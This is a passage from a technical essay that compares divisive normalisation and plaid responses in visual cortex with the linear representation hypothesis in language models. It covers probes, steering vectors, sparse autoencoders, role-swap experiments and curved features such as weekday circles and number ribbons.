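Ringach does not dispute that single neurons normalise, but he points out that their constants differ, as Busse and colleagues found in cats, and so do their pools. In a hypothetical example with three neurons, grating A gives drives of 1, 0 and 0.5 per unit of contrast, and grating B gives 0, 1 and 0.5. Each neuron divides its total drive by the sum of its own constant and the total contrast on the screen. The constants are 10, 10 and 100, and each grating has a contrast of 50.

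| Unit | Response to A | Response to B | Response to the plaid | Plaid response as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (constant 10) | 0.83 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second (constant 10) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Third (constant 100) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The third unit has a large constant, so the extra contrast in the plaid changes its denominator less. Weights of 0.55 fit the first two units but would give the third a response of 0.18, and its actual response is 0.25. The plaid response is therefore outside the plane, even though every unit obeys the normalisation equation exactly.

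The angle in this example is only about 5 degrees, far short of the angles in mice, but differences between pools can make it much larger. Suppose that the contrast of the grating the first two units do not prefer has five times the weight in their denominators. Their responses to the plaid fall to 0.16, while every response to a single grating stays the same, and the angle rises to about 32 degrees. Researchers call this tuned normalisation, because some orientations count for more than others in the denominator. Zayyad and colleagues consider the range of normalisation strengths in their mouse neurons consistent with it, though the factor of five here is illustrative rather than measured.

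When units have different constants, contrast also changes the direction of the population response. The third unit's response to grating A is 7 per cent of the first unit's at a contrast of 5 and 28 per cent at a contrast of 100. As contrast rises, the population response to a grating therefore follows a curve instead of a straight line from the origin.

Tring, Moosavi and colleagues in Ringach's laboratory later examined such curves in *Contrast gain control is a reparameterization of a population response curve*. V1 neurons become less sensitive when recent contrasts have been high, and in earlier recordings some seemed to adjust a great deal and others not at all. The team flashed gratings of seven contrasts at mice in blocks with a low, medium or high average contrast. The responses from all the blocks lay on one curve, and a higher average contrast moved them along it towards the origin.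 If each neuron had adjusted by a different amount, each block would have produced its own curve.

In the example with three units, this corresponds to multiplying every constant by the same factor. Neurons with very different constants may therefore still adjust them together, which suggests that they are more coordinated than their variety would imply. But the experiment used one grating at a time, so it doesn't explain why plaid responses leave the plane.

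### Responses larger than the sum

Division with different constants or pools can reduce the response to a plaid by different amounts in different neurons, but in these examples it cannot make the response larger than the sum. Several groups have nevertheless reported neurons in which a second stimulus increases the response, which they call facilitation.

Muir, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based analysis of pattern motion processing in mouse primary visual cortex*, used plaids made of gratings at right angles and found that most neurons were suppressed, but some were facilitated. They also tried to predict each neuron's plaid responses from its grating responses. In one model, the neuron's plaid response was the sum of its two grating responses multiplied by a factor fitted to that neuron. In another, the neuron responded to the plaid as it would to a single grating moving in the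 same direction. About a quarter of the neurons with selective responses fitted neither model.

Facilitation was more common when the plaids were more varied. In *Specific excitatory connectivity for feature integration in mouse primary visual cortex*, Muir, Molina-Luna and colleagues (2017) recorded 441 responsive neurons, using plaids whose gratings crossed at 45, 90 or 135 degrees. With the full set of plaids, 64 per cent showed facilitation, compared with 39 per cent with the 90-degree plaids alone.

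These percentages are weaker evidence against a normalised sum than they seem. The index in both studies compares a neuron's strongest plaid response with its strongest grating response, not with the sum of two grating responses. A neuron that gives 10 to each grating and 13 to the plaid counts as facilitated, although exact addition would give 20. The median neuron in the later study responded about 22 per cent more strongly to its best plaid than to its best grating, which is still compatible with divisive normalisation. The full set also contained three times as many plaids as the set at right angles, so noise alone would tend to make its strongest measured response higher.

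The neurons' selectivity among plaids is harder to explain away. On a scale where 0 means equal responses to all plaids and 1 means a response to only one, the median selectivity was 0.38, while a model based on the neurons' responses to gratings predicted 0.30. Muir and colleagues then simulated networks of 80,000 neurons. The facilitation did not appear in networks that linked only neurons with similar preferred orientations. It appeared when small groups also included neurons with different preferred orientations, which could amplify one another's responses when both orientations were present.

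### Plaid cells in macaques

The macaque results are more convincing on this point. In *Plaid Detectors in Macaque V1 Revealed by Two-Photon Calcium Imaging*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded from 4,803 neurons in two awake monkeys by imaging a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires. They defined a plaid neuron as one that responded significantly more to its best plaid than to either grating in that plaid. Plaid neurons made up 13.3 per cent of the neurons in one monkey and 18.6 per cent in the other, and they had no significant orientation tuning.

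This definition also uses the larger grating response, not the sum, but the typical plaid neuron's response to the plaid still exceeded the sum. The median index in each set of recordings was at least 0.45, which corresponds to a plaid response about 2.6 times the larger grating response. The sum of two grating responses can be at most twice the larger one.

Neurons tuned for orientation behaved much as normalisation predicts. In about 94 per cent of them, a second grating reduced the response to the preferred one, typically by a little over half. About 8 per cent of the tuned neurons showed both suppression at the preferred orientation and facilitation away from it.

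Guan and colleagues also found a positive correlation between grating and plaid responses in monkeys, whereas the correlation in mice is negative. The two species may therefore produce plaid cells in different ways. The 55-degree angle in mice depends on that negative correlation, so the angle in monkeys may differ.

### Combinations of whiskers

Touch provides a similar example in the mouse barrel cortex, which receives signals from the whiskers. In *Synthesis of a comprehensive population code for contextual features*, Lyall, Mossing and colleagues (2021) trimmed all but five whiskers on one side of each mouse and let the mice sweep the remaining whiskers against five small pistons as they ran. They tested all 31 combinations of pistons, from one at a time to all five together.

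Of the 2,262 neurons that responded to at least one combination, 34.8 per cent did not respond to any single piston. A neuron's response to most combinations was no more than the sum of its responses to the single pistons, but its response to its preferred combination was often far larger than that sum. The neurons' preferences were spread about evenly across all 31 combinations. The researchers found much the same pattern in mouse V1 when they replaced the pistons with five small patches of grating at neighbouring positions.

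The figure of 34.8 per cent probably includes some neurons that respond weakly to single pistons, since a response too small to reach statistical significance counts as none. But the preference for combinations is unlikely to come from noise. Lyall and colleagues used half of the trials to identify each neuron's preferred combination and found the same preferences in the other half. They also found neurons whose responses exceeded the sum when they recorded spikes with electrodes.

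The same neurons therefore show both suppression and facilitation. Averaging over combinations would show a shortfall from the linear sum and suggest normalisation, but it would hide the few combinations that each neuron responds to most.

### Faster growth at low contrast

Even a single grating can produce a larger response than additivity predicts. V1 responses in cats and monkeys typically grow faster than contrast when contrast is low and more slowly above that, according to the review *Response sub-additivity and variability quenching in visual cortex* (Goris, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2024). The normalisation equation gives the same pattern. With an exponent of 2, adding an identical grating at very low contrast quadruples the response, which is twice the sum of the two separate responses.

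The equation describes this change but does not explain how neurons produce it. One proposed circuit is the stabilised supralinear network, a model in which excitatory and inhibitory neurons connect to one another and each neuron's firing rate grows faster than linearly with its input. When the input is weak, the neurons have little effect on each other, so the network's response also grows faster than linearly. As the input gets stronger, the neurons affect each other more. Excitation alone would then make activity grow uncontrollably, but inhibition grows with it and cancels most of the additional input.

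*Analysis of the stabilized supralinear network* (2012) describes a circuit whose response to two gratings is larger than the sum of its responses to each alone when the stimuli are weak (facilitation), and smaller than that sum when they are strong (suppression). The circuit produces both effects without a separate mechanism for division.

This probably does not explain the plaid cells in mice. Ringach's gratings had a contrast of 50 per cent, at which the network should produce suppression. The model also predicts that a mask will suppress inhibitory neurons less than excitatory ones, but later measurements in mice found about the same suppression in both.

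### Where the stripes cross

Those measurements come from *Feedforward mechanisms of cross-orientation interactions in mouse V1* (Barbera, Priebe and Glickfeld, 2022), the most detailed reply to the reports of plaid cells. In their account, whether a mask suppresses or facilitates a neuron can depend on where the mask's stripes fall.

V1 receives its visual input from the thalamus, where each neuron responds to light in a small, roughly round patch of the visual field. When two gratings overlap within that patch, their effects reinforce each other if bright stripes cross and cancel if a bright stripe falls on a dark one. A V1 neuron with sharp orientation tuning collects signals from several patches along a line, so it averages over places where the gratings reinforce and cancel each other. Thalamic responses also level off at high contrast and cannot go below zero, and because of these two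 limits, the net effect on the V1 neuron is suppression. A weakly tuned V1 neuron may draw on patches that lie close together, in which case its response depends on where the stripes cross.

Barbera and colleagues tested this by shifting the mask sideways. The shift significantly changed the plaid response in 468 of 814 neurons, and many went from suppression to facilitation. They therefore object to calling a neuron "plaid-preferring" based on a single arrangement of stripes, and cite the macaque study as an example. The objection also applies to the angle from the plane, because shifting the mask changes the plaid response but should barely affect the average response to either drifting grating. One plane is therefore unlikely to contain the plaid responses for every shift.

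They also tested whether the cortex causes these effects by silencing V1 with light in anaesthetised mice and measuring the current that still reached its neurons from the thalamus. The mask changed this current in the same direction as before in 11 of 12 neurons, and the average suppression was almost identical. This contradicts Heeger's original proposal that V1 neurons inhibit one another, at least for overlapping gratings in mice. The normalisation equation could still hold, because it could describe the result of limits in the thalamus just as well. Goris and colleagues agree that this kind of suppression probably begins before the cortex. But they also cite experiments in macaques and marmosets in which stimulating V1 directly with light while showing a visual stimulus produced a smaller response than the sum of the responses to each alone, so the cortex probably contributes in some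 cases.

The explanation also fits the differences between species. Cat V1 neurons are uniformly well tuned for orientation, monkeys have some weakly tuned neurons, and mice have the widest range of tuning. Facilitation is absent in the cat studies that Barbera and colleagues review, present in monkeys and most common in mice.

### The choice of neurons and stimuli

Mouse neurons that respond well to gratings still show normalisation. Zayyad and colleagues measured a median index of 0.15 with imaging and 0.13 with electrodes, so the recording method does not seem to create the effect. Both medians are below the value of about 0.2 for area MT in macaques. The middle half of the electrode values ran from −0.01 to 0.26, so about a quarter of the recordings showed exact addition or more.

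Barbera and colleagues used the same index with the sign reversed. On the scale of Zayyad and colleagues, their average for imaged neurons was 0.44, which is stronger suppression than averaging would give. They had matched one of the gratings to each neuron's preferred orientation, and when they turned the plaid by 45 degrees, the index fell to 0.15. A population experiment uses the same plaid for every neuron, so neither grating matches most neurons' preferred orientations, and suppression should be weaker.

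Neither set of averages settles the dispute about the plane, because the answer depends on which neurons are analysed. Zayyad and colleagues included only neurons that responded to at least one of the two gratings and were significantly tuned for orientation or direction, which excluded any neuron that responds only to plaids. Of the 493 responsive neurons they imaged, 341 met the tuning requirement.

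Ringach suspects that a similar choice explains why the weighted sum fits well in cats. The 2009 study by Busse and colleagues excluded recordings with very weak orientation tuning, whereas he included every neuron he could identify in his images. Such exclusions can matter a lot. Suppose three units respond to a plaid with the average of their responses to its two gratings, giving (4, 4, 4), and a fourth unit is silent for each grating but gives 6 to the plaid. Excluding the fourth unit changes the joint response's angle from the plane from about 41 degrees to zero.

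The macaque results make this suspicion more plausible. Guan and colleagues note that electrode studies usually use oriented stimuli to find and map neurons, so they could easily miss cells that respond weakly to gratings. This is still a conjecture for cats, though. If weakly tuned neurons are as rare in cats as Barbera and colleagues report, the cat study had few to leave out. Recording from individual cat neurons without selecting for tuning would settle the question.

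### Predictions that survive and predictions that fail

In every species studied, two strong stimuli together usually produce a smaller response than the sum of their separate responses, as normalisation predicts. Well-tuned neurons in these species also show cross-orientation suppression, although the experiments on the thalamus cast doubt on the idea that it comes from a pool of cortical neurons. The amount of suppression varies too much for averaging to be a general rule.

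Subspace invariance fails in mouse V1 and remains uncertain for individual neurons in cats. Giving each neuron its own constant and pool keeps the normalisation equation but removes the prediction of an angle of zero. However, the model then no longer has the single pair of weights that made the population response easy to predict.

The equation fails more seriously for neurons that respond strongly to a combination of stimuli but not at all to its parts. It adds the drives from each stimulus, so if neither stimulus drives the neuron alone, it predicts no response to both together, whatever the denominator. Explaining such a neuron requires another nonlinear step, which might be a threshold, a distortion of the image before it reaches the cortex, or amplification by other cortical neurons.

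## The view that concepts in language models add

Under the linear representation hypothesis, activations are sums of concept vectors, which *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls "feature vectors". The hypothesis closely resembles the linear model of V1 that normalisation replaced.

The idea goes back to word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In 2013, researchers found that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector separated male words from female ones. The pattern is less regular than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings solved 75 per cent of such analogies in one test but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one. The survey also counted 447 new papers that named the hypothesis in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. Many of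 these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

The view that concepts add has practical appeal because, as an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains, researchers can't understand a whole network at once and need to break its activity into parts that they can study separately. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, called a representation linear if features correspond to directions and the vectors of active features add.

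In the 2024 *Circuits Updates* from Anthropic, Olah conceded that this definition had conflated the idea that each feature has a single dimension with the idea that features add and scale. Some features, such as the days of the week, may need a circle instead of a single direction, but Olah thinks most interpretability methods could adapt to such features. He wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if features did not add and scale.

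### Reading, steering and adding

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims, three of which matter here.

The reading claim is that a linear probe can recover a concept from an activation. A probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its accuracy can depend on how researchers define the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

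The steering claim is that adding a concept vector to an activation changes the model's behaviour as expected. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version, in which adding the vector must make the concept more probable in the model's output. Any increase in probability, large or tiny, satisfies this condition.

The additive claim is that the activation for a text x is a sum of concept vectors, each scaled by the strength of its concept:

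f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + zₘ(x) aₘ.

Here a₁ is the vector for the first concept and z₁(x) is how strongly that concept is present in the text. This strength must depend only on the text, not on which other concepts the network is representing. Linear superposition refers only to this claim, not to the other two.

Olah argues that successful probes and steering vectors are evidence that features add and scale. But both can succeed in a network where concepts do not add, such as one that receives a picture of a red or green circle or square and has one unit for each of the four combinations.

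| Picture | Activation | Probe for red (1, 1, 0, 0) | Probe for square (0, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Green circle | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Green square | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both probes are always right. But if each activation were a colour vector plus a shape vector, the activations for the red circle and green square would add up to the same total as those for the red square and green circle, because each pair contains both colours and both shapes. The totals are actually (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so the additive claim is false. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a similar example and concludes that such a network should not be understood as having a "red" feature, even though a probe can predict red.

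Steering can also work in this network. Subtracting the green circle's activation from the red circle's gives (1, 0, −1, 0), a candidate vector for turning green things red. Adding this vector to the green square's activation gives (1, 0, −1, 1). The result is very different from the real activation for a red square, but both probes return 1, so a later layer that used these probes would treat the picture as a red square.

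The additive claim also does not guarantee the reading claim. Garg and colleagues compared how many dimensions linear and nonlinear methods need to recover m features when at most k are active. A number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for a nonlinear method, but for linear probes the number must grow almost as fast as k². A network with too few dimensions for linear probes could therefore store exact sums that only a nonlinear method can separate into features.

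### A probe is not a steering vector

Probes and steering vectors are not interchangeable, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose the steering vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". A probe for "cat" must not respond to happiness, and the weights (1, −0.75) achieve this because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 is zero. For a text about a happy cat, the activation is the sum of the two vectors, (1.6, 0.8), and the probe correctly returns 1.

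Using the probe's weights as a steering vector would be a mistake. The matching probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25), so adding (1, −0.75) to the activation would lower that probe's reading by about 0.94. Trying to make the text more about cats this way would make it much less happy.

In real models too, a probe can detect a concept at a layer where steering fails. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google with 26 layers. The probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Steering worked in later layers, where the model's own output step could already decode the concept. For example, adding a vector at layer 22 to change London answers into Paris ones led the model to complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while adding a vector at layer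 13 had no effect.

In 2024, Park and colleagues established a mathematical link between reading and steering by choosing a suitable way to measure angles between vectors. Lee and colleagues point out that this result covers only the last layer, just before the model converts its activations into scores for the next token. The result doesn't justify assuming the same link in the middle of a network, where researchers often apply steering vectors.

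### What the residual stream adds

The best reason to expect addition in a transformer is that its layers add their outputs to the residual stream. After L layers, the stream h is

h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L,

where e is the initial vector for the token and each o is the output of one layer. If one layer writes a vector for "French" and another writes one for "polite", the stream contains their sum. Storing concepts this way is also convenient for later layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that a neuron can select a linearly represented feature in a single step.

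However, the Michael Jordan example showed that concepts need not add just because the outputs of layers do. The equation holds for every transformer, whatever it has learned, and each layer's output can depend on several concepts at once.

In many current models, each unit in a feed-forward layer computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. Suppose one sum measures concept A, the other measures concept B, and the nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged. The unit gives 1 × 0 = 0 for A alone, 0 × 1 = 0 for B alone and 1 × 1 = 1 for both. Doubling the strength of both concepts gives 2 × 2 = 4, not 2, so the unit is neither additive nor homogeneous. A layer could use such a unit to detect "Michael" and "Jordan" together.

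Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, is also not additive. It takes a weighted average across tokens, and because the weights add up to 1, a token that gets more attention leaves less for the others, much as a strong grating reduces the weight of a weak one in V1. So the architecture makes it easy for a model to add concepts but does not require it to.

### The sum inside a sparse autoencoder

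Researchers often find concept vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes an activation and decides how strongly each dictionary entry is present. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

f(x) ≈ b + z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + zₘ(x) aₘ,

where b is a fixed offset. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides while keeping most of the strengths z at zero.

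A sparse autoencoder's decoder can only scale vectors and add them, so the method assumes addition. An accurate reconstruction is weak evidence for linear superposition, because the encoder can set different strengths for every input. Suppose that a network averages the earlier responses A = (8, 0, 4) and B = (0, 8, 4) when both inputs are present, giving (4, 4, 4). A sparse autoencoder with A and B in its dictionary can reconstruct this exactly by setting both strengths to 0.5. If the responses added, both strengths would be 1, as they are when each input is shown alone.

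For two concepts, the formula allows any positive weights, including those of the normalised sums in cat V1, so it tests something close to subspace invariance. To test linear superposition, researchers would also have to check that a concept's strength stays the same when they add another concept to the text.

A sparse autoencoder can also hide the failure of concepts to add by giving a combination its own dictionary entry. In the network with coloured shapes, four entries, one for each coloured shape, would give a perfect reconstruction. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain why this should be uncommon if activations are sums of separate features. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves effort until that person needs to describe a tree on its own, at which point two separate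 words are more efficient.

Peng and colleagues prove a formal version of this intuition, assuming that each activation is an exact sum of at most K features and that texts contain enough different combinations of them. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must then use at least twice as many features for some texts. They also show that sparse autoencoders too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones, if the number of features allowed per text is suitable.

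This view predicts that sparse autoencoders of different sizes will find many of the same features. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Principal component analysis is an older method that also writes activations as sums, but it uses many vectors for each text. It usually found no shared features, and never more than 15 per cent.

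The overlap suggests that many dictionary entries reflect something stable in the models rather than accidents of training. But it provides little evidence about the concepts' strengths, because a network that halved every concept's strength whenever two were present would have the same concept vectors, and sparse autoencoders could find them just as consistently.

### Swapping roles in a family tree

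*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested addition by editing activations and watching how the models' answers changed. It used 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. It tested them on 14 kinds of problem, covering family trees, comparisons such as age and height, interactions between genes or neurons, and equality between variables.

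Each prompt stated two relationships among three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." It ended with a question about a relationship between them, such as whether Carol's grandmother is Alice. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer unstated relationships, even when the names were random strings of letters.

The researchers first tested what the model stores at a name. They replaced the vectors at every layer for the first mention of "Beth" with the vectors for "Eve" from another prompt, in which Eve was Daisy's daughter. If the vectors for "Eve" had contained the fact that her mother was Daisy, the model should still have answered that way. Instead it answered as if Eve had Beth's mother, Alice, and Beth's daughter, Carol. The vectors therefore seemed to contain a name and an abstract role, such as "the middle person in the chain".

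Qin and colleagues then proposed that the two parts add. They call this the parallelogram hypothesis. For a name n in a role s, it states that

a(n, s) ≈ name(n) + role(s).

Subtracting the vectors for one name in two different roles should cancel the name and leave only the difference between the roles:

a(n, s₂) − a(n, s₁) ≈ role(s₂) − role(s₁).

This difference is the role-swap vector, and it should be the same for every name. The vectors for any two names in any two roles would then form the corners of a parallelogram.

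To estimate the role-swap vector, the researchers recorded the vectors for Daisy in one prompt where she was the grandmother and another where she was the granddaughter, then subtracted the first set from the second. In the prompt about Alice, Beth and Carol, they added the role-swap vector at Alice's name and subtracted it at Carol's, at every layer. If names and roles add, this should make Carol the grandmother and Alice the granddaughter.

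The models' answers changed as predicted for most problems and most models. Qin and colleagues ran 50 trials, each with new names, for each of the 154 combinations of model and problem. They divided the probability of each possible answer by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answers they were comparing. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.2 and the ratios are 4 and 0.25. These ratios therefore measure which answers the models favoured after the swap, but not how close the activations came to an exact parallelogram.

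When the researchers swapped position information between the first two names, the models' answers hardly changed. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the models remembered only the order of the names.

### How far the role swap supports addition

The experiment shows that a role difference measured with one name also works with other names. The test is demanding because the researchers never used Alice or Carol to estimate the vector. Qin and colleagues conclude that the activations divide linearly into a part for names and a part for roles.

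Their conclusion is slightly stronger than the behaviour supports. When the model answers the question, it can use the edited vectors only through attention, which normalises them and then takes certain weighted sums of their entries. Anything those sums leave out could fail to add without affecting the answer. In the coloured-shapes example, which is an extreme case, the steering vector made both probes give the right readings for a red square, although the activation was wrong in all four units.

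The experiment also can't distinguish exact addition from averaging, because every trial combined one name with one role, both at full strength. Suppose a model stored half of the sum, ½ name(n) + ½ role(s), whenever a name and a role occurred together. The role-swap vector would then be half as long for every name, and adding it would still exchange the roles perfectly. Busse and colleagues could distinguish normalisation from fixed weights in V1 only because they varied the contrast of each grating separately. It is hard to vary the strength of a concept through the wording of a text, but steering offers a way to vary it directly.

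Qin and colleagues edited whole vectors in the residual stream, so they did not test whether individual MLP neurons respond additively to concepts. The role swap could work even if an MLP neuron responded only when Alice is the grandmother, just as some neurons in mouse V1 respond only to a plaid.

These results may not extend to unrelated concepts. A name and a role describe the same person, and a model that has to understand stories about new people benefits from being able to attach any name to any role. It may benefit less from keeping other pairs separate, such as a topic and a tone of voice.

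### Steering with more than one vector

If concept vectors add, the effect of steering with several at once should be predictable from the effect of each one. The role swap partly tests this, because it makes two changes together and the model responds to both. But it adds a vector at one name and subtracts the same vector at another, so no single activation receives two different concept vectors.

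Most of the other evidence comes from adding one vector at a time. Billa's explanation of steering does make a prediction about combinations. Write C(h) for the scores that the model's output step gives to each possible next token when the activation is h. Billa treats this step as approximately additive, so that adding a steering vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Applying the same rule twice gives C(h + d₁ + d₂) ≈ C(h) + C(d₁) + C(d₂). If one vector raises the score of "Paris" by 2 and another raises it by 3, the two together should raise it by about 5. In tests of single vectors on three models, the correlation between the target word's predicted score and the actual change in the word's probability was 0.73 to 0.84. This supports the approximation as a rough guide, but the experiments did not check the prediction for two vectors.

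Any such check should use scores rather than probabilities. In one of Billa's tests, the word "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for steering to increase it. Two vectors that each raise a probability from 0.4 to 0.8 can't raise it to 1.2 together, even if their effects on the underlying score add exactly.

A single vector is also not always reliable. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested steering on six models and 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. They increased the strength of the steering vector and fitted a straight line to the change in the model's preference for the desired answer. The slope varied widely between concepts. It tended to be steeper when the activations for the desired and undesired answers were far apart compared with the scatter within each group (correlation 0.76). The slope measures the average effect of steering, but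 it does not establish homogeneity, because a response that levels off at high strengths can have the same slope as one that rises steadily.

Even perfect results from combined steering would not show that the model itself adds concepts, because the experimenter does the adding. Suppose again that a model averages A and B when it reads a text containing both, producing (4, 4, 4). An experimenter who starts with the activation for A and adds the vector for B produces (8, 8, 8). Later layers might respond to this sum exactly as expected, although the model never produces it from a text. Comparing the steered activation with the one the model computes from a text containing both concepts would reveal the difference.

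## The view that concepts in language models do not simply add

Two papers from 2024 challenged the idea that a network's activation is a sum of concept vectors. One reported concepts that lie on circles instead of straight lines, and the other described a small network that distinguishes items by the length of a vector instead of its direction. Researchers have since reported features that appear only when two concepts occur together, and concepts whose representation changes with context. Some of these findings are compatible with addition, because a concept with an unusual shape can still add to every other concept.

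### Days of the week on a circle

A concept represented by a single direction can only be more or less present. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A feature for location might split into latitude and longitude, because these vary more or less independently. The two coordinates of a point on a circle don't vary independently, because each one limits the other.

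To find such features, they grouped dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions in sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In three of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. All three groups ranked in the top 30 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

The models also use some of these circles. Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the weekday problems, so having a circle does not guarantee that a model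 can calculate with it.

Other concepts have more complicated shapes. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that models represent the positions of stars on a sphere. Curved features can still be read linearly. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), probes for indentation and table columns were more than 94 per cent accurate by the middle layers, although some of these quantities occupied several dimensions.

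### Why a circle can still be part of a sum

When a model represents a concept as a circle, each value is a position on the circle, so adding two values gives nonsense. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to a longer vector that points at Tuesday. But if the days occupy one plane and French has a direction outside it, the activation for a French text that mentions Monday can still be the sum of a vector for Monday and a vector for French.

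This is the main reply to the work on circles, and Chris Olah of Anthropic set out what it requires. Each point on the circle must lie on a ray from the origin, so that the angle gives the day and the length gives how strongly the concept is present. Planes for different concepts that are nearly at right angles are enough to let them add. Engels and colleagues accept this. Their revised hypothesis writes the activation as

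f(x) = V₁f₁(x) + V₂f₂(x) + …,

where each fᵢ is now a short list of coordinates instead of a single strength, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own small subspace. They dispute that every concept has one dimension, but they keep the sum.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) provide evidence in *Spokes, not a Ring* that weekdays do add to other information. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined 22 times of day with the seven days of the week. They found that 99.8 per cent of the variation between times was outside the weekday plane, so the two concepts barely overlapped.

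They also took web passages that ended in the name of a day and swapped in each of the other six days. If context and day add, a new context should shift all seven days by the same vector. Activations for the same day were initially widely scattered, typically 0.65 times the circle's radius from their centre. Subtracting each passage's average over the seven days reduced this to 0.23, so a shared shift accounted for about seven eighths of the squared distance. But some contexts changed the size of the circle, which a pure sum would not allow.

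The same experiments weaken the case for the circle as a new kind of feature. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. Seven separate concept vectors that happen to share a plane would explain these results about as well as a continuous circle.

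However, the representations of two days in the same sentence do not add. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Activations stayed near the direction of one day or the other, whereas a sum would point between them. When the prompt favoured neither day, activations were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when it made one day certain. This resembles the winner-take-all competition that Busse and colleagues saw in cat V1, but here it occurs even when the two days are equally likely. The reply about planes does not apply, because both days belong to the same feature.

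### Numbers on a ribbon

Concepts are harder to separate in arithmetic. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sums and products of two-digit numbers in versions of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia with six to eight billion parameters. They read the activation at the equals sign and compared how well several shapes described quantities such as the operands, the carry and the digits of the answer. Each comparison covered one combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the activations.

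Earlier work had placed numbers on a helix, which is the sum of a line for the number's size and a circle for its last digit. Kumar and colleagues found that a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number, fitted best in 1,208 of 1,457 comparisons. A torus, which combines two circles, fitted best in another 230.

Because the radius changes, the effect of the last digit depends on the size of the number, so the two do not simply add. Suppose that the radius is 1 at zero and grows by 0.01 with each number. The step from 20 to 25 crosses the circle and covers a sideways distance of 1.20 + 1.25 = 2.45. The step from 80 to 85 also changes the last digit from 0 to 5, but it covers 3.65. On a helix with a constant radius of 1, both distances would be 2.

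Defenders of addition can answer that a number is one feature with up to five dimensions, and that this feature still adds to others. That is consistent, but they must then give up the idea that size and last digit have separate vectors. The reply about planes supports addition between features only after someone has decided which concepts belong to the same feature.

A shape found when looking for one concept may also come from a related concept. For example, the last digit of 23 × 17 depends only on 3 × 7, so a probe for one can pick up the other. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of such related concepts and refitted the shapes. By their criterion, 81 per cent of 1,330 shapes came from related concepts. This result is consistent with addition, because the criterion also attributes a shape to related concepts when the shape is just the sum of their representations.

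Finally, they replaced the part of the activation within each shape's directions with its average. Accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 when they did the same for all the directions the probe found. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met every criterion for readability, shape, ownership and effect on the answer. The ribbon is therefore good evidence about the geometry of numbers, but weaker evidence that models use that geometry to calculate.

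### Codes that use length

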